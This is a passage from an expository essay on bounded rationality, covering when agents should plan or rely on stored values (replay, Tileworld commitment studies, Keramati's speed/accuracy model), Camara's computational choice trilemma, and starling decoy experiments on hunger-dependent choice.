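One answer is to make the higher-level decision crudely. Schut and Wooldridge explain in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* that Russell and Wefald proposed considering computations one at a time, as if the agent would act immediately after each. This is the myopic policy again, which gives a quick answer but tends to stop computing early.

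Another answer is to limit the time for such decisions. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) study how to divide resources between planning how to solve a problem and solving it. Suppose a program has ten seconds. If it spends one second finding a method that is twice as fast, it can do what would have taken 18 seconds with the original method in the remaining nine. If it spends five seconds finding a method that is three times as fast, it can do only 15 seconds' worth in the remaining five.

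The agent can also learn beforehand when planning is worthwhile. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* describes a neural network that learned when to plan, so it didn't have to compute a plan to find out whether planning would help. This stops the regress by storing the answer to whether to plan. But the stored answer can also go out of date. An agent that learned to act without planning in a stable environment may keep doing so after the environment changes.

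A philosophical reply to the regress is that, at any moment, an agent either acts or keeps deliberating, whether or not it has justified that choice. The regress would prevent action only if the agent had to settle every level before acting. An agent with a default action, such as taking the bus, can always fall back on it.

### Which entries to refresh first

When an agent has time to update only a few entries, the order of updates matters. Programs in the Dyna family, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, use a learned model of the world to update stored values between real actions. Prioritised sweeping improves on updating entries at random by keeping a list of entries that need an update, ordered by how much each one is likely to change. After changing an entry, the program adds to the list the entries for states that lead to that entry's state.

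A large change may not affect what the agent does, so it isn't always useful. *Exploring replay* explains how Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw combined Dyna and prioritised sweeping in 2018 into a rule based on usefulness. Under this rule, an update's value is its gain multiplied by its need. The gain is the extra reward the agent can expect from a state because the update improves its choice there. The need is the discounted number of future visits to that state, as in the successor representation.

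Suppose three entries are out of date:

| Entry | Change in stored value | Gain | Need | Gain × need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Prioritised sweeping would start with A, which has the largest error. Mattar and Daw's rule would start with B and skip A, because correcting A would not change the agent's action.

The rule can miss useful calculations when it is applied to one update at a time, for the same reason that the myopic policy does. In the building with two corridors, suppose someone swaps the rewards at the far ends. The agent should now choose the other corridor at the entrance, but it has to update the middle room before the correction can reach the first room. The middle room has only one way on, so updating its value changes no choice there and has a gain of zero. The agent would have to evaluate the updates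 for the whole corridor together to see that they were worth making.

Brains may also favour useful updates. During replay, patterns of brain activity from past experience recur in rapid sequence. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more beneficial. After people saw the result, replay favoured paths they had recently visited less often. Wimmer and colleagues interpret this as a way of preserving memories, so usefulness for the next choice can't explain all replay.

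The order of updates also affects how much work it takes to repair an inconsistency. In 2024, researchers described an agent with stored instrumental values and expected that it could detect an inconsistency locally but might need a lot of reflection to resolve it. In the number game, five numbers (7, 20, 22, 23 and 44) lead to 22 in one turn. If the program finds that the entry for 22 after six turns should be 80, it has to recheck the entries for those five numbers after five turns. If it changes any of them, it also has to recheck the entries that lead to those.

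How many other entries the program has to correct depends on the size of the error. If the wrong entry was 90, only the entry for 7 needs correcting, from 90 to 88. The other four numbers each have another move worth at least 94, so the error never affected them. If the wrong entry was 99, it was the best available value for all five numbers, so the program has to correct all five entries.

### Plans as stored decisions

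An agent can store a decision as well as a value. Someone who has planned to take the nine o'clock train doesn't reconsider driving at every step on the way to the station. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that agents with limited resources benefit from such plans because they narrow down what the agent has to think about. With David Israel and Martha Pollack, he proposed that an agent should screen out options that conflict with its existing plans, unless an option looks important enough to override this screening. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack states the hypothesis that committing to plans can improve an agent's overall performance even though some of its actions will be suboptimal.

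An agent must still drop a plan when it has a good reason. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, worked out formal conditions for giving up a goal. Constantly checking whether those conditions hold would use up the time the plan was supposed to save, so researchers have used simulations to study how often an agent should check.

Many of these simulations use Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette designed to test such strategies (*Introducing The Tileworld*, 1990). An agent moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider often. They found that commitment was an effective strategy.

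Pollack replicated and extended this result with 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The least committed agent interrupted its actions to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan. On her scale, where higher numbers mean faster change, the most committed agent did significantly better at every rate from 3 to 50. The differences at 1 and 60 were not significant.

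The advantage of commitment grew and then shrank as the world changed faster. In a slow world, the agents had few new options and plenty of time to consider them. Faster change made time spent deliberating more harmful, but each agent also completed a smaller share of its tasks, so missing a good opportunity mattered more. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly all their tasks.

Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent never replanned before finishing a plan, and their cautious agent replanned before every step. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in worlds that changed slowly, but the cautious one overtook it at a rate of change of about 28, on a scale from 1 to 80. When each plan took four time steps to make, the cautious agent did worst. Replanning could hurt even when it took no time, because the agents always planned to go to the nearest hole, which isn't necessarily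 the best plan over a longer period.

A third, adaptive agent decided for itself when to replan. It estimated how many holes had appeared since its last plan, divided the average distance to a place on the grid by that number, and replanned if the result was less than the distance to its current target. For example, with an average distance of 10 and two new holes, it would replan if its target was more than 5 steps away. This agent beat both of the others when planning carried no penalty. When the penalty was high, it scored about as well as the bold agent while making far fewer moves.

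The adaptive agent replanned sooner when planning took longer, whereas under the refresh rule an agent should wait longer when recomputing takes more effort. Schut and Wooldridge explain that when planning is slow, more happens in the world while the agent plans. In the refresh rule, slow planning therefore raises k as well as c. However, the formula their agent used in Tileworld left out the effort of planning, so its behaviour doesn't show that replanning sooner was the best response.

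A bold agent sticks to its plan, so someone watching might see it walk past a new hole to reach one farther away and conclude that it preferred the distant hole. Rarely reconsidering can also protect an agent with cyclic preferences. If it considers only one in ten of a dealer's offers and otherwise keeps what it has, the dealer can pump money from it only a tenth as fast.

### Speed and accuracy in animals and people

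Rats in a T-shaped maze sometimes pause at the junction and turn their heads from one path to the other before choosing. They do this much less after long training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) cites this decline as evidence that rats deliberate at first and later rely on habits, which are faster.

Daw and colleagues' model chooses between planning and cached values according to which is more certain. Keramati and colleagues add the cost of time. Their agent stores a probability distribution for the value of each action and uses the average unless planning is worth the delay. It plans only if

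value of perfect information > average reward per second × time needed to plan

The left-hand side is the expected benefit of learning an action's exact value. This benefit is zero unless learning the value could change the agent's choice, either because another action turns out to be better than the current favourite or because the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The right-hand side is the reward the agent could have earned by acting instead of recomputing.

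Suppose the favourite action is worth 5 and another action is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6. Learning the second action's value has a half chance of improving the choice by 1, so it is worth 0.5. If planning takes two seconds and the agent earns an average reward of 0.2 per second, it gives up 0.4 while planning. This is less than 0.5, so it should plan. If it earns 0.5 per second, it gives up 1 and should rely on the stored values. It should also stop planning once training has narrowed the second action's value to between 3.5 and 4.5, because that action can no longer be better than the favourite.

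The model accounts for several findings from experiments with devalued food. Long training makes the stored values more certain, so planning is no longer worth the delay and the agent becomes insensitive to devaluation. When two actions are equally valuable, resolving even a small uncertainty could change which one looks better, so the agent keeps planning. The model also predicts slower responses when there are more options, as experiments have found.

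Keramati and colleagues assume that planning reveals the exact values, which they acknowledge is not always true. In their model, as in Daw and colleagues' model, the stored distributions do not change when a food loses its value away from the lever. The agent may therefore skip the deliberation that would show they are out of date, just as the commuter may be too confident in the saved time to check the map.

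Similar reasoning now appears in economics. Standard models assume that people already know the best policy, even when economists need advanced methods to compute it. In *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, Ilut and Valchev (2024) instead model people who are uncertain about their Q-values. These people can learn from experience, which takes no mental effort but covers only the actions they have taken, or by reasoning, which takes effort but can cover any action. To support treating thought as effortful, Ilut and Valchev cite 2017 work by Wouter Kool and colleagues on weighing the effort of mental simulation against its benefit.

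Ilut and Valchev measure uncertainty by the variance of an estimate. For a single action, reducing the variance from v₀ to v costs (κ/2) × ln(v₀/v), where κ (kappa) is the price of mental effort. If the person also dislikes uncertainty at a rate of w per unit of variance, and we leave out the model's other benefits of reasoning, the best stopping point is

v = κ / (2w)

With κ = 1 and w = 0.5, the best policy is to reason until the variance falls to 1. For someone who starts with a variance of 4, this adds a reasoning penalty of 0.69 but lowers discomfort by 1.5. Someone who starts at 0.8 is already below 1 and doesn't reason. As with the refresh rule, the best policy leaves some error in place.

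People in this model also experiment more when they are less certain, so their choices are partly random. The same person could choose differently in the same situation with no change in what they want. Two people with identical tastes could also behave differently because their experiences led them to learn different values and think hard about different decisions.

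## When efficient choice and the expected utility axioms conflict

The economist Modibo Camara has shown that a cleverer program often can't remove a bounded agent's inconsistencies without slowing its choices or giving up much of its payoff. For many goals, an agent that chooses quickly and satisfies the expected utility axioms can't guarantee itself any fixed share of the best payoff, while an equally fast agent that breaks the axioms can guarantee half. The proofs rely on conjectures about which problems computers can solve quickly.

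### Many decisions at once

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) considers an agent who makes n decisions together, such as a shopper choosing amounts of n products or an investor choosing between versions of n assets. The outcome is a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and each decision determines one of them. For each number, the agent picks a lottery from a short list. The agent can choose any combination of lotteries, and the same chance event can affect several of them.

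Such a menu is short to describe but contains a huge number of combinations. For example, fifty decisions with two options each can be described by listing only 100 lotteries, but the options can be combined in 2^50 ways, or about 10^15.

Camara calls choices rational if they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function over the lists of numbers, even one that has little to do with what the agent wants. He calls choices tractable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can make them in a time that grows at most polynomially with n, the length of the menu's description. This excludes only very slow methods, since times proportional to n³ and even n^100 count as polynomial, though 2^n does not.

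Tractability restricts how the agent chooses across all possible menus, but it doesn't restrict the choices from any finite number of them, because the agent could have memorised the best answer for each. The memorised answers wouldn't help with the infinitely many other menus.

Some of Camara's theorems also cover agents that receive "advice", which is information prepared before the agent sees the menu. The advice can depend on the length of the menu's description and can take any amount of work to prepare, but its size can grow only polynomially with that length. These theorems therefore still apply to an agent with a large table of stored results, as long as the table stays within that limit.

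The best known of the conjectures is P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. In a 2018 poll of theoretical computer scientists, 88% believed it. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. For agents with advice, Camara needs stronger conjectures. One is that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time solution even with advice. The other, the nonuniform exponential time hypothesis, is that solving it takes exponential time even with advice.

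### Deciding each thing separately

The simplest way to handle many decisions is to make each one without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. With 50 decisions and two options each, the agent evaluates 100 lotteries instead of about 10^15 combinations.

Making each decision separately can lead to a worse outcome when decisions interact. In one of Camara's examples, someone chooses a lottery for each of two kinds of fruit. Each lottery pays out one piece of fruit on a coin flip, and she chooses whether it pays on heads or tails. She can eat only one piece before the rest spoils, so the best plan is to choose heads for one fruit and tails for the other, which guarantees her something to eat. But if she considers each fruit separately, heads and tails look equally good both times, so she may choose heads for both and go hungry half the time.

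Narrow bracketing is always optimal if the utility function is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum with a separate term for each decision:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Camara's first theorem concerns agents that treat all the numbers alike, as an investor might treat income from different assets. If P ≠ NP and such an agent's choices are both rational and tractable, its utility function must be additively separable, so its choices look exactly like narrow bracketing.

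The proof shows that any other symmetric utility function would let the agent solve MAX 2-SAT, a problem that computer scientists believe has no quick solution. In one form of the problem, a host has to make n yes-or-no decisions about a party, such as whether to have music. Each guest has two wishes and is happy if the host grants at least one, and the host must find the decisions that make the most guests happy. A polynomial-time method for solving this problem would prove that P = NP.

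To turn this into a menu of lotteries, suppose a guest is chosen at random. Each of the host's decisions then yields 1 if it grants one of that guest's wishes and 0 if it doesn't. If the host's utility is the largest of these values, as in the fruit example, her expected utility is the share of guests who are happy. An agent that could quickly find the best combination in every such menu could therefore plan the party to make as many guests happy as possible.

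Other utility functions need a different menu. If utility is the square of the total payment, a guest with two granted wishes would add 4 and a guest with one would add 1, although both are happy. Camara corrects this by splitting each guest's turn into three equally likely cases. In the first, each granted wish pays about 0.816, the square root of 2/3. In the second, the host receives 1 for refusing the first wish and 1 for granting the second. In the third, the host receives 1 for granting the first wish and 1 for refusing the second. The average utility is then 14/9 for every happy guest and 2/3 for every unhappy one, so maximising average utility again maximises the number of happy guests.

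The theorem implies that an investor who cares only about total income must be risk-neutral if her choices are rational and tractable, because the only additively separable functions of a total are linear. She would take a 51% chance of €100 over €50 for certain. An investor who is cautious about her total income must violate the axioms in some of her choices, unless she can solve problems that no known computer program can solve quickly.

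Satisfying the axioms in this sense doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Camara cites work by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker (2009) on narrow bracketers who care about total income. From some menus, these people choose one combination when another would give them at least as good a chance of reaching every total and a better chance of reaching some. The exceptions are people whose attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much they already have, like the agent at the junction who minimised the average of e^(−kX).

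Many people seem to bracket narrowly. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) ran experiments on investing, dividing money between people, and shopping. They found that 40–43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0–16% made choices consistent with considering all the decisions together. After they adjusted for how precise each model's predictions were, narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants. This fits Camara's theorem but doesn't confirm its explanation, because people may also bracket in problems small enough to solve exactly.

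### Planning for each place to live

Most goals don't treat all decisions alike. In Camara's main example, a consumer chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. Sunscreen doesn't make a coat any more or less useful, but the value of both depends on the location. Suppose the values are as follows:

| | Sunny town | Cold town |
|---|---|---|
| Living there | 4 | 4 |
| Buying sunscreen | +3 | −1 |
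| Buying a coat | −3 | +2 |
| Total for the best plan | 7 | 6 |

The consumer moves to the sunny town and buys only sunscreen. If the shops had no sunscreen, the sunny town would be worth 4, so she would move to the cold town and buy a coat. Someone who watched only her clothes shopping would see her decision about the coat depend on the supply of sunscreen, even though her choices fit a single utility function.

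The agent uses a method Camara calls dynamic choice bracketing. For each town, she works out the best decision about each product separately and stores the resulting plan. She then compares the towns' totals and follows the plan for the best town. This is dynamic programming, with the stored plans indexed by town. With 10 towns and 20 products that she can either buy or not buy, she evaluates 400 combinations of town, product and decision. If she checked every complete plan, she would have to compare more than 10 million.

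In the general method, the agent goes through the decisions in a fixed order. For each decision, it stores the best option for every combination of later choices that could affect which option is best. Once it has made those later choices, it looks up the stored option. If each decision has two options and the best one depends on 10 later decisions, the agent stores 1,024 entries. If it depends on 100, the agent stores more than 10^30. The method is tractable only if the number of later decisions that the best option depends on grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

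Camara's second and third theorems describe which utility functions allow this. Picture a graph with a dot for each decision, where a line connects two dots if the utility function cannot be split into one part that does not depend on the first decision and another that does not depend on the second. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all directly connected to each other, that can be made by deleting dots or merging connected ones. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows at most in proportion to log n, where n is the number of decisions.

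In the consumer's drawing, the location is connected to every product, but no two products are connected. The Hadwiger number is therefore 2 regardless of the number of products, so her utility function is Hadwiger separable. (The paper gives the number as 1, but its definition implies 2.) If a shopper considers breakfast foods together, and fruit together, but ignores any connection between the two groups, the Hadwiger number is the size of the larger group. If a utility function treats all decisions alike, either every pair is connected or none is, so Hadwiger separability is the same as additive separability.

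The second theorem states that if an agent's choices are rational and tractable, even with advice, its utility function must be Hadwiger separable. The third states that an agent with such a utility function can find the best combination of choices in polynomial time with advice, if it can compute the function efficiently. The method, dynamic choice bracketing, stores plans without violating any of the axioms, and its advice includes a diagram of which decisions interact.

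### The trilemma

So far, the utility function has been whatever function fits the agent's choices. Camara then supposes that the agent has a goal of its own, its terminal utility, which may differ from that function. If the terminal utility is not Hadwiger separable, no tractable method always finds the best option. The agent can still satisfy the axioms by acting as if it had a simpler goal, but its choices can then be much worse by its terminal utility.

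Suppose an investor wants to maximise the average square root of her total income. She has 100 investments, each with two versions, and there are 102 equally likely scenarios. The separate version of each investment pays 1 in a scenario of its own, such as scenario 37 for investment 37. The shared version of every investment pays 1 in scenarios 101 and 102.

Considered alone, the shared version is better because it is twice as likely to pay. An investor who brackets narrowly therefore chooses it every time. She receives 100 in two scenarios and nothing in the other hundred, so the average square root is 2 × 10 / 102 = 0.20. If she had chosen the shared version once and the separate version 99 times, she would have received 1 in every scenario except one, for an average of 101/102 = 0.99. Her share of the best result falls as the number of investments grows:

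| Investments | Best average | Average with narrow bracketing | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 2% |

A cleverer but still tractable way of satisfying the axioms would have the same problem. By the second theorem, the utility function that fits the agent's choices must be Hadwiger separable, so relatively few pairs of decisions interact. Camara shows that there must then be a group of at least about n / log n decisions, no two of which interact. On a menu like the investor's that involves only this group, the agent ignores how the payoffs are related. As n grows, the share of the best payoff that the agent can guarantee falls to zero.

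Yet the greedy algorithm guarantees at least half of the best possible result. It makes the decisions one at a time, choosing whatever is best given the choices already made and assuming that all later numbers will be zero. The greedy investor chooses the shared version of the first investment because it is more likely to pay. A second shared investment would then raise the average by only 2 × (√2 − 1) / 102, or about 0.83/102, while a separate one would raise it by 1/102. She therefore chooses the separate version from then on and gets the best possible result.

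The greedy algorithm doesn't always do so well. Suppose the coin in the fruit example lands tails 51% of the time, and the second fruit is available only on tails. The algorithm also chooses tails for the first fruit, so the person eats 51% of the time. Choosing heads for the first fruit would have guaranteed something to eat. The algorithm would have found this plan if it had processed the fruits in the opposite order, so its choices can depend on the order even when the order doesn't affect what any given plan yields.

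The guarantee of half holds if increasing a number never reduces the agent's payoff and each increase is worth no more when the agent already has more. Camara's fourth theorem combines this with the falling share for agents that satisfy the axioms. He calls the result a "choice trilemma", because for many goals an agent can have any two of three properties but not all three:

- It can choose in polynomial time and satisfy the axioms by dynamic choice bracketing.
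- It can satisfy the axioms and get the best payoff by comparing every combination, which takes too long.
- It can choose in polynomial time and guarantee at least half of the best payoff by using the greedy algorithm, which breaks the axioms.

The greedy algorithm breaks the continuity axiom because it gives absolute priority to earlier decisions. Suppose option A produces the numbers (1, 0), option B (0, 1) and option C (0, 0). An agent that gives the first number absolute priority ranks A above B and B above C. Continuity requires some lottery between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any chance of A, however small, makes the lottery better than B, and with no chance of A, the agent gets C, which is worse than B.

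Dropping the continuity axiom wouldn't remove the conflict, because other good methods break different conditions. An agent can run both the greedy algorithm and a tractable method that satisfies the axioms, then take whichever result is better for its goal. On any menu, it does at least as well as the method that satisfies the axioms, and it still guarantees at least half of the best expected payoff. But the utility function that explains its choices changes from menu to menu, so it can choose one option over another in one menu and reverse that choice in a different menu. Another method chooses partly at random. When the agent's payoff is the largest of the n numbers, this method guarantees about 63% of the best expected payoff, but the agent may choose differently when it faces the same menu twice.

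The theorem applies to tractable methods in general and does not show that caching causes these violations. Dynamic choice bracketing satisfies the axioms even though it relies on stored plans, and the greedy algorithm violates them without using any values saved from earlier problems. The theorem does show that a cache of polynomial size can't resolve the conflict, because the cache would count as advice.

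### How far the result reaches

Camara's results concern the hardest menus. A method might find the best option within a minute in 99% of menus but take a year in the rest. In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara notes that an agent could stop after a minute and choose a worse option in the remaining 1%. This agent would be tractable but not rational under the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. He concludes that anyone who finds such an agent reasonable should object to the definition of rationality.

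This is a good reply for the first two theorems, but the trilemma also measures the payoff on the worst menu. The investor does badly because someone designed her menu to exploit narrow bracketing. If such menus are rare, the theorem does not rule out that an agent that satisfies the axioms might get nearly the best payoff on average.

The theorems also concern what happens as n grows, and they do not specify a number of decisions at which the conflict begins. An investor with four investments can easily compare all 16 combinations, so she can satisfy the axioms and get the best payoff.

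Another objection is that people are not Turing machines. Camara replies that the argument requires only that people cannot solve these hard problems quickly. If someone could always make the choices he classes as intractable, we could give that person menus based on 3-SAT or MAX 2-SAT and read off the solutions.

In 2011, Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reached a seemingly opposite result for consumers who choose bundles of goods within a budget. They showed that if some utility function fits a finite set of a consumer's choices, a tractable one does too. An economist with such data could therefore never find evidence that the consumer was maximising something too hard to compute. By contrast, Camara's model involves risk and describes how the agent would choose from every possible menu.

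The two results are closer than they seem because Hadwiger separability limits only how interactions grow as the number of decisions, n, increases, so a finite set of choices can't violate it on its own. If a utility function fits choices involving 50 decisions, another function with the same interactions among those 50 and none among later decisions fits them just as well. Camara's restriction becomes testable if we also assume that the agent treats all decisions alike. Under that assumption, someone who pays a small fee to get one fruit on heads and the other on tails reveals a utility function that isn't additively separable. If P ≠ NP, she can't keep maximising that function in polynomial time as the menus grow.

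### Other standards for bounded agents

If good performance can require breaking the axioms, a bounded agent needs a different standard. One candidate is bounded optimality, which judges an agent's program by how well it performs on the agent's machine. A program that used the greedy algorithm could meet this standard. A program that bracketed narrowly could too, if the environment rarely produced menus like the investor's, because the standard depends on expected results, not the worst case. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* argues that designers can construct programs that provably meet the standard, and defines a weaker, asymptotic version that may be easier to achieve.

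Another approach includes computational effort in the agent's utility. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe an agent that chooses an algorithm and whose utility depends on both the algorithm's result and its complexity. For example, someone wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. For a large number, passing can be the best choice, even though a standard expected utility maximiser would know the answer and never pass.

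The same approach can explain why first impressions matter. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for correctly guessing whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1. Each clue is right 80% of the time, and reading one takes effort worth 0.1 points. The first clue raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 80%, so it is worth reading. Further clues would improve the guess too little to justify the effort, so the agent stops. If the first clue indicates 1 and the next nine indicate 0, the agent guesses 1. Another agent given the same ten clues in reverse order would guess 0.

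Halpern and Pass apply similar reasoning to Harvard professors' choice of health plans. When a new plan was offered, professors who already had a plan chose it much less often than newly hired professors did. Like the commuter deciding whether to check the map, a professor who is content with her plan should examine the new one only if the expected improvement is worth the effort. A new professor has to examine some plan anyway, so she is more likely to choose the new one even if her tastes are the same.

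This framework can also assign a value to a stored partial result. Suppose a safe has a combination of 40 binary digits and contains a secret worth $1 million. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so by the usual measure this information has zero value. But it reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. If the agent has time for only a million attempts, its expected winnings rise from about $1 to about $1 million.

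The approach has a loophole like the memorised answers in Camara's model. For any particular number, one of two trivial programs, "always answer prime" or "always answer not prime", is fast and correct. Halpern and Pass therefore let the agent be uncertain about which program is right, or require it to choose a program before seeing the number. They also leave open what counts as complexity, which makes the framework flexible but means an observer could explain almost any choice by assuming that the alternatives took too much effort to consider.

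Limiting the agent's memory avoids having to assign a disutility to effort. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* describes a family of simple agents that have a fixed number of memory states and make repeated choices in a changing world. As the number of states grows, their performance approaches the optimum, provided the world changes rarely enough. They also reproduce patterns of human behavior observed in a series of experiments.

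*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a criterion for learning over an endless series of decisions. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard theory requires the agent to work out the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. Under the paper's criterion, an agent that faces many such choices and can't predict the digits must learn to value each digit at 0.5 and take the 0.6.

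At each decision, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. The standard requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average. It also requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates. The agent can keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the hypothesis's predictions by a total that grows without limit.

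Suppose one hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.9 but yields only 0.5 on average. Its record falls by an average of 0.4 with each test, so the agent can reject it. If another hypothesis predicts 0.6 and always yields 0.6, its record stays at zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be at least 0.6, and because the agent can't overestimate on average, its average reward must also be at least 0.6.

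Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, but all of them receive a small allowance so they can bid again later. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

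An agent can meet this standard even if its preferences violate the expected utility axioms, and whether a modified version could guarantee other forms of coherence is an open question. The standard does limit how much a dealer can take from the agent. If an easily identified option always guarantees a certain payoff, the agent earns at least that much on average in the long run. However, the standard covers only the reward from the current decision, not that decision's effect on later ones.

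The standard can also correct a stable misranking, such as the commuter's mistaken belief that cycling is slower than the bus. Every morning, the hypothesis "cycle and expect to arrive in 25 minutes" predicts a shorter trip than the 30-minute bus. If the commuter considers this hypothesis, she has to keep testing it, and because its prediction is accurate, she can't reject it forever. But the standard has no deadline, so she could take the bus for 50 years and still meet the standard.

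## Telling a stored shortcut from a preference

A commuter who took the bus for 50 years might like buses, or she might once have saved the wrong travel time for cycling. A friend who mistook that error for a preference could give her a bus pass when she needed a map. Inconsistent choices are just as hard to interpret. A cycle or reversal in an agent's choices might come from stored values, a change in what the agent wants, or a circumstance the observer has missed.

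### Adding the store to the description

An observer can make any inconsistency disappear by describing the agent's situation in more detail. For example, the agent's stored comparisons of three cafés may form a cycle: "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The observer could also record the contents of the store and the entry the agent looked up. Together, these determine the choice, so a utility function can assign 1 to whatever the agent chooses given that store and entry, and 0 to everything else. Having A after looking up "A over B" then counts as a different option from having A after looking up "C over A". The comparisons no longer share any options, so they can't contradict each other.

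But this works for every agent, and the function doesn't predict what the agent would do with a store it has never had. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the general case, in which an observer can justify any policy with a reward function that gives 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for any other. By this standard, no agent makes a mistake, including the stamp collector who pays 30 cents to get her own stamp back.

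A hidden circumstance can explain choices that look inconsistent. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight afterwards, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences look cyclic only because her hunger changed between the choices. Hunger is a good explanation because we can check it without looking at the choice it is supposed to explain. For example, we could give her a large meal first and predict that she would turn down the lamb.

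An explanation that relies on stored values should meet the same standard. We can test one in a computer program by reading the table, changing one entry and checking whether the program's choice changes as predicted. To test one in an animal, an experimenter has to control what the animal learns and when.

### Starlings, decoys and hunger

Schuck-Paim and colleagues used this approach to test a claim that animals choose irrationally. Earlier experiments had found that adding a poor option, or decoy, could change an animal's preference between two better ones, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But an animal has to learn about the options by trying them, and if the options are food, the decoy also affects how much the animal eats.

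In the experiment, European starlings pecked at coloured keys, each of which delivered a certain amount of food after a certain delay. A pause of 60 seconds followed each delivery. The last column includes this pause:

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
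| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Each bird trained with the slow decoy in one treatment and the small decoy in another. The slow decoy gives as much food as the large option but takes twice as long, so it should make the large option more attractive if animals judge options by comparing them with the others available. But the slow decoy also gives about four times as much food per minute as the small one, so birds that trained with it would be less hungry.

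The first experiment left out the decoys and instead gave ten birds as much free food as each decoy would have supplied. The birds preferred the large option overall, but more strongly when they had received less free food (p < 0.008).

Another six birds trained with the decoys and ate whatever they earned. They also tended to prefer the large option more strongly when the decoy was the small one (p = 0.06). A further six received extra food so that their total intake was the same with either decoy. Schuck-Paim and colleagues found no significant difference in these birds' preferences (p = 0.68).

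Hunger also explains other details better than comparison does. The shift went in the opposite direction from the one the comparison theories predicted. Among the birds with uncontrolled intake, the preference for the large option grew faster during a session with the small decoy than with the slow one, as we would expect if differences in hunger built up as the birds ate. Within a treatment, whether the decoy was present at the moment of choice made no significant difference.

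The samples were small, though. A p-value of 0.06 narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and a test on six birds could easily miss a moderate effect in the group with equal intake. Finding an almost significant result in one group and a clearly non-significant one in another also doesn't show that the groups differ. The strongest evidence comes from the first experiment, which changed only the amount of food. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animal choice.

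They do suggest it might explain some earlier results. In one study, grey jays first made 25 choices between raisins in tubes. One group could collect up to three raisins at a time and the other only one, so the first group gathered about 62 on average and the second 25. Both groups then chose between one raisin near the entrance of a tube and three raisins further in, where a bird might feel less safe. The second group was more willing to go further in. The original researchers attributed this to the options each group had earlier, but the second group also had less food stored. Nobody had yet repeated the experiment with equal amounts of food.

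The hidden variable in the starling experiment was hunger rather than a stored value, but hunger can also affect what an animal stores. Each starling learned about the keys and chose between them in the same treatment, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects of hunger during learning from its effects during choice. In later work, Pompilio and Kacelnik trained starlings on one option when the birds were hungry and on another when they had recently eaten. The birds tended to prefer the option they had learned about when hungry, sometimes even when it meant a longer wait for food.

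Suppose a pellet is worth 3 to a hungry bird and 1 to a well-fed one. A bird that trains on the red key when hungry and the green key when full might store a value of 3 for red and 1 for green. In the test, its hunger is the same for both keys, so a pellet from either is worth the same, but the stored values still favour red. Like the people who learned relative values, the bird has stored a number without the circumstances that produced it. Feeding the bird before the test would not correct the stored values, but training it on both keys at the same level of hunger would prevent the error.

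### Tests that should change the choice

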